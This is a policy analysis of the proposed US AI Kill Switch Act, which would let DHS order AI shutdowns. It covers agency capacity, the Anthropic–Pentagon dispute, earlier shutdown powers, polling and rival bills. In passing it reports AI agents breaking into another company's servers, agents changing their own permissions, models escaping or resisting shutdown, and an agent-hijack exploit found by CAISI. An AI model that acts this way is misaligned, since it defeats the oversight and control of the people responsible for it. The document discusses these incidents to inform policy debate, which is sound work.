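The bill's deadlines would be hard to meet even for a fully staffed agency. CISA would have 90 days to write rules on which companies are covered, what controls they must keep and how they report incidents. In 2022 Congress told the agency to write a rule on how critical infrastructure companies must report cyberattacks, and it was still revising that rule in February 2026, according to Defense One's *CISA to furlough most of its workforce under impending DHS shutdown* (2026). CISA could also be short of staff when a model gets out of control. The same article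 reports that only a third of CISA's staff would have stayed at work if DHS funding lapsed that month.

CISA has experience giving urgent instructions. It can issue emergency directives to federal civilian agencies, and in December 2020 it told them to disconnect SolarWinds network-management software that Russian spies had compromised. In October 2026, it gave agencies two days to deal with flaws in the programming language PHP that attackers were already exploiting, according to *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

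A CISA directive tells a government agency to protect its own computers. The June 2026 directive on security updates, for example, did not apply to federal contractors, as *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes. A shutdown order, however, would tell a private company to stop selling its main product, and the company might sue. Homeland Security would then need lawyers and AI specialists who could defend the order in court within days.

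The directives also show that orders without an end date can stay in force for years. In early 2026 CISA retired ten at once, the oldest from 2019, according to HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews* reports that a review had found that agencies had done the required work or that a standing directive now covered it. A shutdown order that outlasted its purpose by even a month could ruin a small AI company, whereas an old instruction about software updates does little harm.

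### The government's AI testers

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is better placed than CISA to judge whether a model is out of control or a jailbreak is serious, because it has more relevant expertise. It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In 2025, by OpenAI's account, CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT's agent. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could take over the computer it was using about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

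CAISI would also have difficulties as the decision-maker. CyberScoop reports that CAISI has not finished its security standards for AI agents, and MeriTalk reports that the administration has proposed cuts to its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies might share less with CAISI if its testers could shut down their models. Aviation divides similar jobs between two agencies, one that investigates accidents and another that grounds aircraft.

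Moving the power to Commerce would not remove it from politics either, because that department issued the June export-control letter against Anthropic. The bill would make better use of CAISI if it required the center's written technical assessment before any shutdown order, or within a day after the order in an emergency. As drafted, it requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult the Secretary of Commerce but doesn't require either of them to consult CAISI's testers.

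### The administration's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the government used security powers against Anthropic after the two disagreed about contract terms for military use of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the Pentagon held that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

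On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon had threatened both to label the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to remove Claude's restrictions. He pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth took three actions against Anthropic on 27 February and 3 March. They labelled it a national security risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The order calls the record behind the government's justification "slim".

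The judge, Rita Lin, had already blocked the measures temporarily on 26 March. She wrote that the Pentagon's own records cited Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press", and she called the punishment "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (quoted in Field, *Judge sides with Anthropic to temporarily block the Pentagon’s ban*). The D.C. Circuit later sided with the Pentagon on this point, so the courts have not settled it. Whichever court is right, officials used a power meant for security threats against a company for refusing a contract term.

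The AI Kill Switch Act would not have let DHS do the same in that case. Refusing a contract term is not a covered incident. The Secretary could only have given orders to Anthropic about its technology, and could not have told thousands of contractors to stop dealing with the company. A ban that covered business unrelated to the military would also have been hard to defend as proportionate.

These limits would be weaker if the company had recently had an incident. Anthropic has since disclosed four break-ins by its models. If DHS decided that the testing exclusion did not cover one of them, a hostile official would have the grounds that were missing in February. The Secretary could then treat Anthropic more harshly than a friendlier company whose model had done something similar. Courts expect agencies to explain such differences, but Anthropic would be offline while it argued its case.

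Several of the bill's other safeguards would have done little. The Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence both work for the president, who gave the February directive himself, so consulting them would probably not have stopped it. The bill sets no deadline for the report to Congress. It sends a company's appeal to the D.C. Circuit, which refused to pause the Pentagon's action. Anthropic got quick relief only from Judge Lin's court, less than a month after the measures began.

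A smaller order could be easier to abuse. After an incident, the Secretary could order a company to suspend an account that DHS itself had identified as a risk. Suppose a newspaper was using an AI agent to investigate the department, and the agent changed its own permissions. DHS could call the newspaper's account a risk and demand its suspension. The bill lets the AI company appeal but not the newspaper, and the company might not want to fight DHS over one customer. Congress could require DHS to give the account holder its reasons, and let the account holder appeal too.

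### Foreign customers

CyberScoop's warning about foreign trust has some basis in earlier events. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the US imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied cutting off its services to the court.

The Pentagon itself did not want to depend on a supplier that might interfere with its systems. One fear in the California case was that Anthropic could "become a saboteur". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that the company's lawyer replied that it could not stop, change or turn off a model the military was using. A foreign ministry that buys access to a model on American servers is not protected from such interference.

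The AI Kill Switch Act, with its defined triggers and court review, should worry foreign customers less than the export letter that cut them off from Fable 5 overnight. But the Act would not replace the export power. A hospital in Germany could lose its model under either law, and an official who could not meet the Act's conditions might use the export power instead. Congress could make the bill more reassuring by barring Commerce from using export controls to shut down a model worldwide, and by requiring DHS to treat foreign and American users alike unless the incident justified treating them differently.

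### The 2010 "internet kill switch"

Congress has considered a similar power before. In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. The bill would have let the president declare a national cyber emergency if an attack on critical infrastructure was under way or imminent. A new centre within DHS could then have ordered the owners of that infrastructure to take emergency measures.

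Critics called this an internet kill switch. Lieberman strengthened their case by telling CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that the United States needed the same ability. Civil liberties groups wrote to the sponsors asking for a narrower power with more protection for free speech.

The bill already had some important limits. Measures had to be the least disruptive feasible, and they lapsed after 30 days unless the president renewed them. In committee, the sponsors agreed that measures could not continue beyond 120 days without Congress's approval.

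The sponsors defended their bill much as Lieu defends his. They argued that the Communications Act of 1934 already gave the president power over communications networks, and that their bill was more precise. A new version, introduced in 2011 weeks after Egypt's government had cut off the country's internet, went further by declaring that no federal official could shut down the internet, even under the 1934 act. The senators were offering to limit the old power in return for the new one. Lieu and Moran have not offered a similar limit on export controls. Neither version of the senators' bill became law.

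### SOP 303

A DHS protocol for shutting down mobile networks shows what can happen when the rules are secret. In July 2005, after bombs exploded on London's transport system, US authorities cut mobile service in several New York tunnels in case someone tried to set off a bomb by phone. They did so without properly coordinating with the phone companies or other agencies. In 2006, a federal communications body responded by creating the protocol, Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303), for cutting off and restoring mobile service in an emergency.

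According to a public summary, the process starts when a state's homeland security adviser or DHS's operations centre asks for a shutdown. A national coordinating centre checks that the request is genuine and asks a series of questions, which DHS has not published, to establish whether the shutdown is necessary. It then notifies the phone companies. A similar process restores the service.

Public concern grew in August 2011, when the San Francisco area's rail operator, BART, cut mobile service in some of its stations to disrupt a protest. BART controlled the equipment, so it did not need SOP 303. The following year the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked DHS for the full protocol and the questions. DHS withheld nearly all of it, and the group sued.

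A district judge ruled for the group in 2013, but the D.C. Circuit reversed most of that decision in 2015. Freedom-of-information law lets the government withhold law-enforcement records if publishing them could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life or safety. The appeals court held that DHS did not have to identify the people at risk. It accepted that criminals who knew the protocol might impersonate officials and interfere with a shutdown. It then sent the case back to determine whether DHS could safely release any parts of the protocol.

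Here is how the three compare:

| | 2010 Senate bill | SOP 303 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An actual or imminent attack on critical infrastructure | An emergency, with secret criteria | An incident that has occurred |
| Limit on the measure | Least disruptive feasible | Questions about necessity, kept secret | Proportionate to the incident |
| End date | 30 days, renewable | None made public | None |
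| Check on official requests | Presidential declaration | Coordinating centre verifies each one | None specified |
| Outside review | Congress must approve measures beyond 120 days | None made public | D.C. Circuit, if the company asks |

The AI Kill Switch Act has a stricter trigger than the 2010 bill. It is also far more open than SOP 303, because its definitions would be public and the company would tell users about an order. But DHS would still need internal criteria for deciding whether to suspend an account or order a full shutdown, and the D.C. Circuit's 2015 ruling would help DHS keep these criteria secret. DHS has good reason to hide passwords and contact details, but Congress could require it to publish the criteria.

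The missing end date is harder to excuse, because the 2010 bill included one from the start. "Least disruptive" is also a better standard than "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of an incident, because it would make DHS consider whether disabling one capability would be enough.

### Who should decide

The company should act first, because its engineers can see the model's records and stop the model within minutes. But engineers can't be the only safeguard, because they can misread warnings, as OpenAI's staff did with the June alert. CAISI would judge technical evidence better than CISA or a court, but it can only study what it has access to.

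Courts are the best protection against political misuse, and they can act faster than the bill implies. After the BART shutdown, California passed a law requiring public bodies to get a judge's order before they interrupt communications service. In an extreme emergency they can act first, but must apply to a judge within hours. Federal wiretap law similarly lets officials start some urgent wiretaps without a court order if they apply for one within 48 hours.

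Congress could combine these strengths. DHS could order a company to stop a model immediately, based on short written findings, but the order would lapse after 48 hours unless a judge extended it. CAISI would give the judge its own assessment. A judge would have little time to understand a complicated system, and might defer to DHS in the first few days. Even so, an official who had to defend an order within two days would find it harder to invent a justification later.

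The bill gives the company 48 hours to ask the Secretary who issued the order to reconsider it. A rule like the one for wiretaps would instead require the Secretary to go before a judge within 48 hours.

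## Supporters, rival bills and progress in Congress

Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with endorsements from five advocacy groups and a poll in which 86% of voters wanted an off switch for AI. By late October, 11 other House members had joined them. The bill is still in its first committee. In September, one senator blocked a milder version that would have let the companies keep control of the switch.

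### The five groups behind the bill

The groups want the bill for different reasons. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, makes a commercial case in the sponsors' press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office. He says that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that developers who can shut down their agents will release products sooner and win customers from rivals who can't. If he is right, AI companies have a good reason to build these controls without a law. A better argument for requiring them is that customers can't easily check whether a supplier's off switch works before it's needed.

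Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, points out that no law guarantees that a company can stop its own model. He wants Congress to act before a crisis forces it to.

Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the bill a common-sense safeguard. Carson's statement refers to "a credible risk of catastrophic harm" in the sponsors' release, but only to "serious risks" on the group's website. That web page, MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, correctly says that the Secretary could order a shutdown only after a serious incident.

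ControlAI wants to go much further than this bill. Connor Leahy, its US executive director, calls the bill a great step but says more work is needed on the risk that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute treats the bill as a matter of national security. He expects frontier models to be able to run cyberattacks at machine speed and, soon, to give meaningful help with chemical and biological weapons. These dangers would come mostly from people deliberately misusing a model, and the bill addresses such misuse mainly after it has caused mass harm.

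Beall wants American AI to accelerate, while Leahy fears where it is heading. An off switch is one of the few measures both can support, which helps explain why Lieu and Moran chose it. But their release lists no AI company among the supporters, and no organisation representing the hospitals, banks or other businesses that might lose access to a model.

### What the 86% poll measured

The sponsors say that 86% of voters support "this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability", and attribute the figure to the AI Policy Institute, a polling and advocacy group. Their release does not give the question's wording or the sample size.

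The figure probably comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a survey of 1,007 likely voters with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. Respondents agreed or disagreed with three statements about controlling advanced AI, and more than four in five wanted "a guaranteed off switch".

Sampling error could not turn 86% agreement into a minority. The format is a bigger concern, because people tend to agree with statements that a pollster puts to them, especially when the statement mentions no drawbacks. The same survey asked eight other questions about federal oversight of advanced AI, five of which made people choose between two positions. Support ranged from 59%, for national-security testing of the most capable models, to 78%. This range shows how much the answer depends on the question, though it doesn't show that the 86% is wrong, because the questions concerned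 different policies.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) came out in June, before the bill existed and before anyone outside OpenAI and Hugging Face knew about the July break-in. Voters might be keener on an off switch now. But if this is the right survey, it could not have asked them about H.R. 9917, and people who want AI to have an off switch may not want the Secretary of Homeland Security to use it. The 86% figure is good evidence of support for making companies keep a shutdown capability, which Kennedy's Senate bill would also do. It does not establish Leahy's claim that Americans overwhelmingly support giving the government the power to use it.

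The pollster also seems close to one of the bill's backers. In the AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, which reports a January 2026 survey, Beall of the AI Policy Network refers to "our polling". The numbers may still be accurate, but this is a reason to compare them with other pollsters' results.

Fox News has polled registered voters on AI regulation twice in the past year. In the more recent poll, 40% thought it extremely urgent for the government to address the issue and another 37% thought it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The earlier poll is more relevant to the dispute over Homeland Security because it covered who should regulate AI. Voters agreed much less about that than about the pace of development, where eight in ten favoured a careful approach over a rapid one meant to stay ahead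 of countries such as China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

A University of Maryland survey presented people with arguments for and against regulation. The arguments for it did significantly better, and 79% of respondents then favoured requiring AI programs that make decisions to pass a government test before use, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. The overall figure had barely changed since 2024. These results and those from Fox News support Lieu's claim that voters of both parties want AI regulation, but they don't cover a kill switch or which official should be able to turn a model off.

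### The claim about a shared funder

One critic calls the coalition "manufactured". According to a summary of the critic's article in thenote.app's *The Manufactured 'Bipartisan' Push For An AI Kill Switch*, the five groups largely trace back to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy that mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The summary lists Coefficient Giving as a primary funder of the Future of Life Institute, the Alliance for Secure AI and Carson's group, but does not say that ControlAI or the AI Policy Network receive its money.

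The claim is very probably wrong about the Future of Life Institute. The institute's largest known gift was cryptocurrency tokens worth about $665 million, donated in 2021 by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Open Philanthropy's announced grants to the institute in earlier years totaled well under 1% of that. The summary includes no amounts, dates or grant records for the other two groups, so the claim about them is unproven.

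If two or three of the groups shared a large funder, they might not have reached their views independently, so Congress should give less weight to the number of endorsements. The shared funding would not affect whether the bill is a good idea.

The critic's arguments about the bill itself are partly right. According to the summary, companies would have no timely recourse or judicial review. They could seek review in the D.C. Circuit, though it might come too late to help. The critic also predicts a "licensing wall" that would protect the big laboratories from startups. However, the bill creates no licence, and its revenue threshold would exempt startups unless DHS lowered it.

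The article also suggests that OpenAI gains from exaggerating the danger, because fear of AI justifies rules that its smaller competitors can't afford. OpenAI may well benefit from such rules, but it did not invent the break-in, which Hugging Face disclosed first.

### The White House and the AI companies

The White House does not appear to have taken a public position on H.R. 9917. On the day Lieu and Moran introduced it, an official said only that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had received a briefing on OpenAI's disclosure and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The administration forced two Anthropic models offline in June, but it has also said it does not want to license new models, and its export-control chief doubts that more regulation would improve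 security.

None of the largest AI companies appears to have endorsed or opposed the bill. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment in July, according to a news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process. The bill has a similar purpose but lacks some of the procedure Anthropic asked for, such as findings based on technical facts.

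Their chief executives have become much more willing to ask for limits. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the industry must slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day and Elon Musk added his support, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. These statements are weak evidence that they would accept this bill, because slowing the development of new models is different from letting DHS switch off one that is already earning money.

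Google has tended to resist rules on AI models themselves. It opposed the European Union's plan to classify general-purpose models as high-risk and argued for regulating particular uses instead, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). An industry group with ties to Google also opposed New York's RAISE Act, partly because the act might conflict with federal policy. The institute campaigns for such laws and backs H.R. 9917, so it is not a neutral judge of Google's record.

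### The main alternatives

Several other proposals deal with the same danger. They differ mostly in who would act and whether that would happen before or after something went wrong.

| Proposal | Main requirements | Who would act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Shutdown controls and incident reports | The company, or DHS after an incident | In a House committee |
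| AI Emergency Button Act | A kill switch in advanced models | The company | Stalled since an objection on 16 September |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Developers and accredited auditors | Introduced; a sponsor has outlined changes |
| Sanders's superintelligence bill | A permanent ban on superintelligence | A new federal AI department | Announced on 23 September |
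| Amodei's November proposals | Risk assessments, outside testing and a wait between models | The government, which could block risky training | No bill |
| California's SB 1047 | Full-shutdown capability and safety testing | The company | Vetoed in 2024 |

A bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require companies to build a switch but let them decide when to use it. This removes the main danger of political abuse, because no official could turn off a critic's model. But the bill would have done little about the July break-in, because OpenAI already had a way to stop its agents. It would help most if a company wanted a reliable way to stop its model but didn't have one.

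Moran also has an AI Incident Reporting Act. Going by its title, it overlaps with the reporting requirement in H.R. 9917, the part of that bill least likely to worry companies.

The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is meant to find problems earlier. On the day the Kill Switch Act was introduced, Reuters described a bipartisan bill from six House members that appears to be the same one. It would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo security audits by independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, and would create a new post in the department to oversee AI security.

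An auditor might have noticed in June that OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on hacking tests, or that the test machines could reach the internet through the package service. Under H.R. 9917, DHS could not have acted on either weakness until it led to an incident. But an audit is little use once agents are inside another company's servers. The two bills could work well together because audits would reduce the number of emergencies and orders would deal with the rest.

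Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, would intervene even earlier. Before OpenAI's announcement, he proposed requiring companies to submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release. In November, Amodei proposed a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory risk assessments, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies use a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

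Warner's plan would not have covered the OpenAI prototype, because OpenAI never meant to release it, but Amodei's might have, because it would let the government block training it considered too risky. Officials would then have to predict danger from a model that did not yet exist, which is much harder than judging an incident that has already happened.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the most drastic, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It addresses Leahy's concerns more closely than H.R. 9917 does, but a ban on superintelligence alone would not have stopped the models that attacked real companies in July, because they were not superintelligent.

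### The dispute over state law

The hardest bargaining over AI in the House may be about state laws. Congress can pre-empt these, replacing state rules with a federal statute on the same subject. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, would have pre-empted state AI rules for three years. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, Broadband Breakfast reports.

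A requirement to keep shutdown controls does not obviously fall into any of those areas, so a state might still be able to pass one. The state would have less freedom to require reports when a model escaped or resisted a shutdown.

Lieu accepts that federal rules can replace state ones if Congress sets a reasonable standard. In November he asked the industry whether it wanted the federal government to regulate AI or "50 states to do it". But he wants the federal standard to be a minimum that states could exceed, and would reject a bill that made it a maximum. Trahan moved towards that position on 19 November, when she published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would keep state laws offering more protection and replace weaker ones. She had not published the revised text by the end of the month.

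A federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, works easily for disclosure because a company can satisfy every state by following the strictest rule. It would work less well for emergency orders. If California let its own officials shut down models, they might order one offline that DHS would leave running. A company that couldn't separate its Californian users from the rest might have to shut the model down for everyone, as Anthropic did when it couldn't identify its foreign users. If Congress adds H.R. 9917 to a larger AI bill, it should settle whether states can give such orders.

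### California's earlier attempt

California's legislature passed a bill with a shutdown requirement two years before Lieu and Moran wrote theirs. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training a large model. A full shutdown meant stopping training, the model itself and any modified versions, as long as the developer controlled them.

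Companies would also have had to guarantee to a new state body that they would not develop models with "a hazardous capability", such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, according to *Outcry from big AI firms over California AI kill switch bill* (2024). That article describes the version the state senate had passed by June, which legislators later softened before sending the bill to the governor.

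The final text's cost threshold resembles the one in H.R. 9917. The text applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train and cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. Unlike H.R. 9917, it specified that these were the prices at the start of training. It also required developers carrying out a shutdown to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. H.R. 9917 requires DHS to consider that only when it writes its rules.

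The biggest difference is that SB 1047 gave no state agency an emergency power to order a shutdown. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the law and asked a judge for an injunction, but the company would normally have decided whether to shut a model down. In that respect, SB 1047 was closer to Kennedy's bill than to Lieu's.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same objection would apply to H.R. 9917's $100 million threshold, although DHS could lower it, whereas California's regulators would have had less freedom to change theirs.

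According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind opposed SB 1047, arguing that it would burden developers and stifle innovation, and that state oversight could fragment regulation. A federal law would address the concern about fragmentation but not the one about the burden on developers, which is likely to return if H.R. 9917 gets a hearing.

California passed a frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to keep an off switch. Developers have 15 days to report most incidents, the same deadline as in H.R. 9917.

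### The Senate exchange of 16 September

Kennedy took his AI Emergency Button Act to the Senate floor and asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill at once, without a recorded vote, if no senator objects. He chose this method because he saw little chance of passing anything more ambitious. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and probably during the session after them.

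He said that anyone who wanted to sell an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch, and that the company, not the government, would be responsible for using it. He warned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, could in the worst case put a model beyond human control. He said he wanted to balance innovation and public safety, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

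Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. He said Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements on it, and that an open-ended rule could affect search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because he thought another study could cause more delay.

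Paul's question about doctors is fair to ask of any bill that does not clearly say which AI systems it covers. H.R. 9917 addresses it reasonably, because a clinic that used an AI product to check prescriptions would be far below the revenue threshold, and a company such as OpenAI or Google would have to keep the switch. The clinic could still lose the product if DHS ordered that company to stop the model behind it.

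He gave reporters a further reason the next day, saying it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor, as quoted in Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). He wanted to hear from people in the industry and debate how to regulate it. This is a sound objection to Kennedy's method, since unanimous consent allows no committee amendments and very little scrutiny.

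Kennedy's impatience is understandable too. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, met lawmakers and technology executives three years ago to plan AI legislation, and Congress has passed no limits on AI development since. Obernolte chaired a House task force on AI throughout the last Congress, with Lieu as co-chairman. Congress does not need a new committee to decide whether a company should be able to turn off its own product, though a committee might learn something about superintelligence.

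Paul's objection defeated only the request for immediate passage, although the Washington Examiner headlined its report *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026). Kennedy could ask again or try to get the bill through a committee. But he told Fox News that there was "no appetite in my caucus" for regulating AI, so Paul was not the only obstacle.

Other senators had been just as pessimistic the day before. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed unfinished business such as the budget and election security, then asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Two months after the break-in at Hugging Face became public, Warner said that Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment", as quoted by Stanciuc.

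The exchange is a bad sign for H.R. 9917, which would go further than Kennedy's bill by giving a federal department the power to use the switch. Paul also chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, which would probably receive any bill the House passed to add powers to the Homeland Security Act.

### H.R. 9917 since July

Nobody joined Lieu and Moran for almost eight weeks, which included the August recess. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, became cosponsors on 15 September, three days after Amodei called for a slowdown. Six more Democrats joined on 1 October, two on 5 October, and Chris Pappas of New Hampshire on 19 October.

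The bill had 12 listed cosponsors in the U.S. House of Representatives as of late October, including Moran. Ten were Democrats. Counting Lieu, 13 members had signed the bill, or 3% of the House. Many bills pass with fewer cosponsors, because members can vote for a bill they haven't signed. But Republicans control the House until January, and only two of them had signed.

The list shows no roll-call votes, and Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, has a lot of influence over whether it takes up the bill. He has been active on AI security, but his best-known work concerns American companies' use of Chinese models, which H.R. 9917 would barely affect.

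Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November elections and the start of the new Congress. "This is a common sense idea that should be put into law," he told Bloomberg Government on 9 November. In early December, about four weeks of the session remained, including the holidays.

The usual route, through the committee and then a vote in each chamber, would be very hard to finish in that time. House leaders could use a faster procedure called suspension of the rules, which limits debate and bans floor amendments, but it needs a two-thirds majority, or 290 votes if all 435 members voted. The Senate would still need either 60 votes to end debate or unanimous consent, which Paul or any other senator could block. Leaders could also attach the text to a spending or defence bill that Congress has to pass anyway. That may be the most realistic option,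 but it would leave little opportunity to fix the bill's definitions first.

On 18 November, House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus by acclamation. The post ranks fourth in the party's House leadership, and he will be the first Asian American to hold it. He takes over on 3 January, when Democrats will also take control of the House.

Ted Lieu set out his plans on 1 December at a conference in Washington. He intends to release a second bill, on AI safety, testing and disclosure, before the end of the year, according to Saxena (2026) in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*. The bill's standards would be a minimum that states could exceed, an approach he compared with that of HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law.

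Lieu also said that Congress should write broad standards and leave the details to agencies, because specific rules could go out of date. H.R. 9917 already works this way, since DHS would revise the bill's coverage and technical requirements every year. People who think H.R. 9917 gives officials too much discretion will probably have the same complaint about his next bill. He told the industry, "You're gonna get regulated," and said that having no regulation was no longer an option.

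### If this Congress ends without a vote

H.R. 9917 will lapse on 3 January if it has not become law. Lieu and Moran could introduce the same text the next day, but it would be a new bill with a new number, and committee consideration would start over. The cosponsors would also have to sign on again, which only those still in the House could do.

Bill numbers are reused in later Congresses. In the 2021–2022 Congress, H.R. 9279 was a bill to let more enlisted members of the armed forces attend the Naval Postgraduate School. It went to the Armed Services Committee in November 2022 and got no further. LegiScan's *US HB9279* (2026), a page about the unrelated bill that now has the number, lists the earlier bill as "Introduced - Dead".

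Lieu and Moran would lose less by starting again than most sponsors would, because their bill has made so little progress. Starting again would also let them correct the wording without amending it in committee. Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the House floor, and Lieu expects them to hold more hearings and votes on AI.

His new post will not help him much outside the House. The Senate could ignore the bill, and President Trump could veto it. To survive a veto, the bill would need support from many more Republicans than the two who had signed on to it by October.
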